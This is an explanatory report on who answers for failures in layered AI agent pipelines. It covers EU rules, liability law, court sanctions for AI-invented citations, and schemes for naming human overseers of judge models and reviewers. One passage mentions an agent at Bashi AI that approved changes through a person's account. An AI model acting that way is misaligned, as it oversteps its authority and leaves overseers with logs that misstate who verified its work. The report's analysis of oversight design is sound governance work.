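Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, keep automation bias in mind, override its output and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the requirements assume people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. The insurer can easily hold back a price until someone has read the file, but following 100,000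 decisions a month is much harder. Article 14 does not specify how many of those decisions people must read.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. They must take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the necessary support. A reviewer whose quota allows 90 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes could argue that she lacked this support. If she is right, her employer breached the Act by setting the quota, whatever she approved.

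Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires a provider to build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, but does not clearly require the deployer to carry them out. This reading may be too pessimistic. If the instructions said that a person must read every price above a certain sum, an insurer that read a random 1% would hardly be following them. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement them. The criticism is stronger where a provider's instructions are vague.

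### Two people and a six-month log

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

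The word "separately" matters because people sometimes check less when they can see a reliable colleague's verdicts. A deployer that showed the second person the first person's answer could easily lose some of the benefit of a second check, even if both people signed the form.

Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each match. A record like the one at Bashi AI, where an agent approved changes through a person's account, would appear to meet this rule but would not. The Act does not require two people to check a health-insurance price or a refused claim.

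Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for a dispute, because a customer who learns a year later why their price was high may find that the insurer has deleted the verdicts. The deletion would also hurt the insurer if the log would have shown that its staff had acted reasonably.

### Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028

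These duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as pricing health insurance. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

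The delay may last longer for systems already in use. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. An insurer that launched its pricing pipeline in November 2027 could keep running it under the old conditions. Whether moving from a two-flag to a three-flag rule would count as a significant change is debatable. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

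### Who answers for a tool?

Some companies that affect an agent's decisions are neither providers nor deployers. Suppose the task agent looks up each policy with another company's search tool, and the tool fails to return an amendment. Every later model then works from outdated text. Gardhouse and colleagues call the position of these toolmakers perhaps the thorniest many-hands problem for agents, because they fall outside the Act's main roles even when the agent depends on their tools.

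The Act deals with these companies mainly through contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will produce the cooperation needed. The July 2026 amendment added fines for breaching the duty, which should improve compliance. But a supplier that makes its tool public under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. An open-source policy-search tool could therefore cause the error, and its maker would owe the insurer no information under Article 25.

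Responsibility can also move from one company to another. If the insurer adapts a general-purpose AI system to price health policies, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must cooperate with the insurer, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving access for tests. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

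Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 would make it harder for a developer to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service and keep selling to insurers. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. However, an insurer that ignores a genuine exclusion could take on all of a provider's duties with little of the knowledge needed to fulfil them.

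### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act offers the customer no compensation, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, may help people injured by AI. An injured person claiming under it must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

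The official text of the new rules gave the wrong starting date until May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules were to cover products marketed after 9 December 2026. The old rules cover products marketed before that day, so neither set would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The corrected Article 2 reads "after 8 December 2026", which closes the gap.

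Article 4 explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, under one of the Directive's recitals, the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can also be a company that develops a product for its own use, so an insurer that built its own pipeline could qualify.

That would rarely help the customer whose claim was refused. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the unpaid €8,000, which is a financial loss. The rain did damage her property, but she would have to persuade a court that a system for deciding claims had failed to provide the *safety* she was entitled to expect. She would have a better argument if a health insurer's pipeline had refused urgent treatment and her condition had worsened.

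The Directive fits a pipeline inside a physical product much better. In a home-heating system, for example, an AI agent might set the boiler each night while three judge models check the setting, with two flags needed to stop it. If the agent turns the heating off during a hard frost, and one judge flags the setting but two approve it, the heating stays off, and burst pipes might do €20,000 of damage to the house.

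| Question | Article | Answer for the frozen house |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable? | 8 | The maker of the heating system, and the developer of a built-in model if the model was defective and made the system defective |
| Must the owner divide the blame? | 12 | No, she can claim the full €20,000 from any company that is liable |
| What if an outsider also contributed, such as a weather service with a wrong forecast? | 13 | The companies still owe her the full sum |
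| What if she ignored a warning on her phone? | 13 | A court may reduce or refuse compensation |
| Can the company that pays recover money from the others? | 14 | Yes, under national law |
| Can the sales contract exclude all this? | 15 | No |

The developer of the approving judges has a possible defence under Article 11, which exempts the maker of a component from liability if the defect in the finished product came from that product's design. The developer could argue that its judges performed as described and that the heating company caused the failure by requiring two flags when one judge had already flagged the danger. The heating company could not use this defence, but it could reply that the approving judges were defective, since Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. A judge model fits that description well,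 although a court probably would not treat every missed error as a defect.

A checker that the heating company used only while writing its software would not be part of the product that the owner bought. Its developer would therefore probably not be liable as the maker of a component, even if the checker missed the bug that led to the burst pipes. The heating company would be liable whether or not the checker was part of the product.

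Small software companies get some protection from claims by larger customers. If a start-up supplied a defective judge and the heating company had agreed to waive its claims against the start-up, the heating company could not recover the €20,000 from it. The owner could still sue the start-up directly despite the waiver.

### How the owner can prove it

The owner of the frozen house cannot see the models' logs, and she could not interpret them if she did. Under the European Union's new rules, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

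Article 10 also requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose relevant evidence when it has to, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

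This is a sensible response to the difficulty of tracing failures. The owner has to show that the heating system was defective, but not which model inside it failed. The companies can argue about that among themselves. The owner normally has three years to sue, so a company that deletes its logs as soon as the AI Act allows could lose its best means of rebutting a presumption.

A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but the test is strict, because the company's own ignorance is not enough. A company that sold three judges with a shared blind spot could hardly rely on it, because researchers have already published methods for measuring how often judges fail together. Member states may also remove the defence for certain products, in which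 case the company would have to pay even for an undiscoverable defect.

### Lacey v. State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a federal trial court in California dealt with an AI error that had passed through several people. The case is a dispute between a policyholder and her insurer, but the court's order on the error concerns the policyholder's own lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates.

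A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline for a legal brief and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers put the material into the brief. They did not know it came from AI, and they did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. He thought some of the citations were persuasive, looked them up and could not find two. When he asked the lawyers about this, K&L Gates removed those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. In the covering email, the firm thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI.

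Wilner identified three failures: using AI without disclosing it, filing the brief without checking it, and filing it again after a warning. He thought the last was perhaps the worst. He found that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was reckless and "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out the brief, refused the policyholder the documents she sought, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for Wilner's fees and $5,000 went towards its legal costs.

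Wilner held the two firms jointly and severally liable for the money, so State Farm could collect all of it from either. He did not divide it between the firm that had used AI and the firm that had failed to check the result. "This was a collective debacle", he wrote. He did not penalise any of the individual lawyers, because they had fully admitted their mistakes and sincerely apologised. The policyholder was not at fault and paid none of the money, but she lost her chance to obtain the documents.

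The order weakens any defense that relies on an earlier or later check. Ellis George could not excuse itself by pointing to the lawyers who received the outline, since sending it without a warning had put them at risk, nor could K&L Gates by saying that the research came from a colleague. A manager who passes an untested model's verdicts to a reviewer without saying how often they are wrong is in much the same position as Ellis George.

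But a court might not treat the insurer's pipeline the same way. Lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, while a claims reviewer who clicks "approve" may not have made any such promise. Wilner was also imposing a sanction, not awarding damages. He set the amount to deter other lawyers and charged the firms only $5,000 of the nearly $25,000 that State Farm's lawyers said they had spent.

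Courts can also penalise people separately. The *ai sanction cases archive* (2025) describes *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, in which a federal court found fabrications in a plaintiff's filings. In December 2025 the court ordered the plaintiff to pay $1,000 and his former lawyer to pay $4,000 and attend a course on citations invented by AI. These sums punish each person's conduct rather than divide a loss between them, so the orders do not settle how damages should be split between the operator of an AI agent and the person who reviews its work.

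### American rules for AI developers

In the United States, ordinary state law would decide most claims over a refused insurance payment. Some states have also passed laws for AI developers, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Both acts focus on large developers, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this focus may miss the risks from highly capable agents that smaller companies build or use.

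A new law could go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The customer with the leaking roof might try to use such a law against the developer of the insurer's judges, since she is a third party. She would have to show that wrongly approving a refusal counts as an action against her, even though the insurer made the decision and sent the letter. The developer would probably reply that the insurer chose to act on the judges' votes and to let two approvals outweigh a flag.

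## How can responsibility be assigned before anything fails?

An insurer can decide in advance who is responsible for preventing a failure, while courts and regulators mostly decide who answers for one after it happens. Thompson recommends assigning responsibility in advance, and British financial regulators have required a version of this since 2016. Several proposals for AI agents now follow the same idea, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works for them.

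### Thompson's overseers

Thompson calls his proposal *prospective design responsibility*. After a failure, investigators separate individuals' mistakes from defects in how the organisation was set up. The organisation then names particular people as overseers to monitor its structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect that job and the organisation fails again, they are to blame for the neglect, however many other people contributed to the failure. Thompson thinks overseers need an office of their own, and that adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough.

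He contrasts two American commissions to show why investigators must look at individuals as well as structure. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a bipartisan political body, and its report left reformers unsure whose job to change. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

The other commission investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Most of its seven members were independent experts. They traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" at three companies, including supervisors ignoring early warnings about key equipment. Thompson also identifies a structural defect, since the agency regulating offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. The government later split the agency into three.

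The contrast is smaller than Thompson suggests, because the Deepwater Horizon commission did not try to assign specific blame either. But the commission described what people did precisely enough to show which jobs needed changing. The insurer has a conflict like the drilling agency's if the manager who must keep the claims queue short also decides how many flags are needed to stop a refusal.

Thompson admits that his remedy for many hands adds more hands, but he replies that the new overseers have no other job and no interest that conflicts with oversight. He worries more about putting overseers above other overseers, because each level tends to repeat the work of the one below, and somebody must then oversee the top level. An insurer that added a second meta-evaluator to check the first would have both problems.

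He accepts a higher level if it has a different task. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings could lose business. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board to assign a rating agency to each new security, based on the agencies' performance. The board would not have reviewed any ratings. The final law left the proposal out. The insurer could copy the proposal by having someone outside the claims department choose the judges, which would stop the department from picking lenient ones to keep the queue short.

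Overseers also need both independence and knowledge. Thompson recognises that these conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. His cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, since the rating board was never created.

### The Senior Managers Regime in British finance

Britain has tried assigning responsibility to named people in advance across its financial industry. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016, and regulators later decided to extend it to other financial firms, including insurers (Brandman and Paley, *'Reasonable steps' for senior managers*). Every senior manager must have a statement of responsibilities setting out what they are accountable for, according to the *SMCR compliance guide* from Skillcast, a compliance-training company. Senior managers generally need a regulator's approval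 before starting. The firm itself must certify at least once a year that other influential staff are fit for their roles.

Skillcast's *What is SMCR Duty of Responsibility?* explains that regulators can act against a senior manager over a firm's breach in her area if they show that she failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent or stop it. She is not automatically at fault when something goes wrong. She can delegate, but she must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee how they do the job, under a rule listed in Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. A head of claims who left refusals to three models and never asked what they missed would struggle to show that she had overseen the work.

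By mid-2024, regulators had successfully concluded only three cases against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. The third concerned a Mr Hunter, who at various times did some or all of the work of a bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. His case shows a limit of naming who is responsible, because three posts that should check one another provide little protection when one person fills them.

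The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, is more positive. Its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as "widely regarded as having improved the safety and soundness" of financial firms. But the PRA is judging its own rules, and banks faced many other reforms after the crisis. Three cases in eight years could mean that managers became more careful, or that a failure to take reasonable steps is hard to prove.

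The insurer can still copy the paperwork at little cost. If it dates each statement of responsibilities, a head of claims who started last week will not take the blame for a threshold her predecessor set.

### Singapore's framework and LAAF

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has applied a similar idea to AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, suggests that organisations divide duties among four groups. Leaders set the permitted uses; product teams build, test and monitor the agents; security teams protect them; and users follow the policies and report problems.

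Making a team responsible still leaves the problem of many hands. One of IMDA's case studies comes closer to what Thompson wants. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports, and a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. Other staff advise on risk, maintain the system and check each draft.

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Taken literally, this would require someone to approve every refusal letter, though IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It also recommends blocking an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. At the insurer, a refusal due for review would then wait until someone had read it, even if the queue was long.

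Some of IMDA's suggestions for checking the reviewers would mislead the insurer. IMDA proposes tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, since a low rate may mean they approve everything. But if the models err independently, only about one in 1,600 of the insurer's outgoing decisions is wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would hardly ever overrule one. The share of planted wrong refusals that each reviewer finds is a better measure. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. If all but one of the reviewers skim the files, this check could flag the one who reads them.

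Singapore's rules are still changing. In July 2026 its financial regulator and a group of firms proposed checkpoints that would verify and record an AI agent's intended action before it takes effect (Xinhua, *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance*, 2026). In November a minister, Jasmin Lau, told parliament that the government was still working on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

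Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and arranged their findings in four layers, each with an accountable party: the model and its origins, the application built around it, human review, and governance and redress. They also want every override, change of settings and sign-off traced to a named individual, which would cover the two-flag rule. But the accountable party for the top layer is the organisation itself, and they do not name one person to answer for the whole system.

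Their most important finding is that researchers have tested human oversight mostly in simulations and have rarely measured how often reviewers overrule a system in real use. Yet regulations are most detailed in this area. LAAF is untested, and it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which does not happen in the insurer's pipeline.

### Where should people review?

An insurer that names an owner for each layer also has to decide how to measure that owner's work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, warns against judging an agent by results that later checks have already corrected, a problem he calls *masking*. If the insurer's models err independently, about 99.94% of the decisions that go out are right. Doubling the task agent's error rate from 2% to 4% would lower that figure only to about 99.87%, and a manager who saw nothing else might not notice. Azevedo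 recommends recording quality both before and after each correction.

He also gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a target:

share reviewed ≥ (p − q) / ((1 − q) × c)

Here q is the share of outputs that are already right, p is the target, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the insurer wants no more than 20 wrong decisions a month to go out, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors they read. They must then stop 42 of the 62 wrong decisions. Reading every decision would stop about 50, so they must read 85% of all decisions, or about 83,000 a month. If the models share the 10% blind spot and 214 wrong decisions reach the reviewers, the formula gives 113%, so no sampling rate is high enough. Azevedo would then advise against delegating the task until somebody improves the system or divides the task into easier parts.

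Changes earlier in the pipeline can achieve more with less work. If the models err independently, cutting the task agent's error rate from 2% to about 0.65% would have the same effect as reading those 83,000 decisions, and acting on single flags would reduce the errors to about five. Azevedo similarly uses his formulas to recommend, for a reconstructed software project, improving an early reviewer before adding effort at the final gate.

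The project and Azevedo's simulations are the only tests of the theory, and he built the simulations on the same assumptions as the formulas. One assumption is that components fail independently, which is doubtful for AI judges. Azevedo recognises the danger. When a source shared by several components failed in one simulation, average quality hardly changed, but quality at the final step dropped by 29%. His advice to keep separate records before and after correction does not depend on the formulas, and the insurer could follow it immediately.

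### A responsibility table for the insurer

The table assigns an owner to every layer and another to the whole pipeline. The insurer would write a person's name and a starting date beside each post.

| Layer | Owner | What the owner must know | What the owner can stop | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent and the claim file | Head of claims automation | Which claims the agent gets wrong, and what the file may lack | The agent's use for any type of claim | Share of decisions that are wrong before any check, now 2% |
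| Judges and flag rule | Manager of automated checks | Which errors the judges miss together, and what each flag rule lets through | Any judge, and any rule that lets too much through | Share of known errors the judges pass, and share of correct decisions they hold up |
| Meta-evaluator | Head of model testing | How it performs on errors the judges have passed | Its use, and its access to the judges' verdicts | Share of those errors it stops: 70% if errors are independent, 18% with the blind spot |
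| Human review | Head of claims review | How long a file takes to check | Any letter under review, and any quota that leaves too little time | Share of planted wrong refusals that reviewers find, and share of correct decisions they hold up |
| Whole pipeline | A director with no target for clearing claims | How the layers affect one another, and how many wrong decisions go out | All unread refusals, and any other owner's setting | Wrong decisions sent out each month, estimated from a random recheck |

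Each of the first four owners answers for her own layer's results before a later layer corrects them, so the manager of automated checks cannot take credit for errors that the meta-evaluator stops. She also answers for correct decisions that her checks hold back, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by stopping everything.

Only the director's measure would reveal a bad connection between layers that each work as expected. Her staff should choose the known errors used to test the others, so that no owner can pick easy ones. Her staff should also do the random recheck without seeing the models' verdicts, since an auditor who reads other checkers' conclusions tends to repeat them.

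Her task is to judge whether the arrangement works and to change it if it doesn't, rather than to serve as a fifth checker of individual claims. Similarly, the proposed rating board would have assigned rating agencies without rating securities itself. The board of directors can oversee her without another layer of review by reading her monthly estimate and her reasons for any change.

### From 1% to 5%, or to the disputed decisions

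The owners will have to decide which files human reviewers read. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a file properly, a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month, and reviewers recognise every error they read. A disputed decision is one that goes out even though one judge flagged it. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions, as before, there are about 5,700 disputed decisions a month.

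| What people read | Decisions a month | Full-time reviewers needed | Errors found if models err independently (of 62) | Errors found with the blind spot (of 214) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 980 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Random 5% | 4,900 | 5.4 | 3 | 11 |
| Every disputed decision | 5,700 | 6.3 | 57 | 13 |
| Every disputed decision and 1% of the rest | 6,600 | 7.4 | 57 | 15 |

Raising the random sample to 5% takes five times as much work and still leaves 59 of the 62 errors unread. Its main benefit is helping the director learn whether the models share the blind spot. Reviewers would find about three errors a month if the models err independently and about 11 if they share it, so she could probably tell within a month or two. With a 1% sample, she would have to wait much longer.

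Having a person review only a sample of outputs hardly changes who can be at fault. The reviewer can be to blame for the three errors she might read, but whoever set the review rate is still responsible for sending out the other 59 unread.

Reading every disputed decision changes this much more. If the models err independently, 57 of the 62 wrong decisions reach a person, who sees a flag on the screen and has ten minutes to check it. A reviewer who ignores the flag is probably at fault. Flagged refusals no longer go out unread under the two-flag rule, so the manager who set that rule is much less responsible. If the models share the blind spot, only 13 of the 214 errors reach a reviewer, and the main question is why the insurer relied on such similar models.

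All of this assumes that the insurer hires the extra staff. If it sends all 5,700 disputed decisions to the people who now read 980, they will have about 100 seconds for each, and whoever set that pace will again be to blame for most missed errors.

### What can go wrong with naming people

A named owner can become a scapegoat, because executives may find it easier to fire that person than to ask why the layer failed. The "reasonable steps" standard offers some protection by making the outcome depend on what the owner did, not only on whose name was in the table. The column showing what each owner can stop also helps, because the insurer should not hold someone responsible for a layer if it cannot fill in that column for them.

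Formal authority may also have little effect in practice. Thompson mentions Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser who had regular access to the President under Bill Clinton but believed that George W. Bush's administration had downgraded his office. The insurer's director could lose influence in the same way if the chief executive ignored her whenever the queue grew. She should therefore be able to stop unread refusals without asking permission, and the insurer should record every time someone overrules her. If the board refuses her request for reviewers, that record will show who took the risk.

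The insurer cannot give its manager of automated checks the authority to order a judge's developer to fix it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a company using a model usually cannot control the model's developer or force it to announce changes, and they think accountability most often breaks down at this boundary. But the manager can require notice of updates in the contract, retest the judge after each one, and stop using it if it gets worse. She should be responsible for doing those things, and the developer should be responsible for any flaw it hid.

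The hardest objection to settle is that everyone else may become less careful once one person is responsible for the whole. The evidence is mixed. Teams of AI agents often did better with a named safety lead, but managers may not behave like AI agents. In Cymek's experiments, people who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone. None of the studies described here of the Senior Managers Regime measured whether junior staff became less careful.

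The insurer can reduce the risk by keeping the four separate measures after it appoints the director. If the manager of automated checks stops testing new versions of the judges because she expects the director's recheck to catch any problem, the judges will pass more of the known errors, and the monthly figure beside her name will show it.
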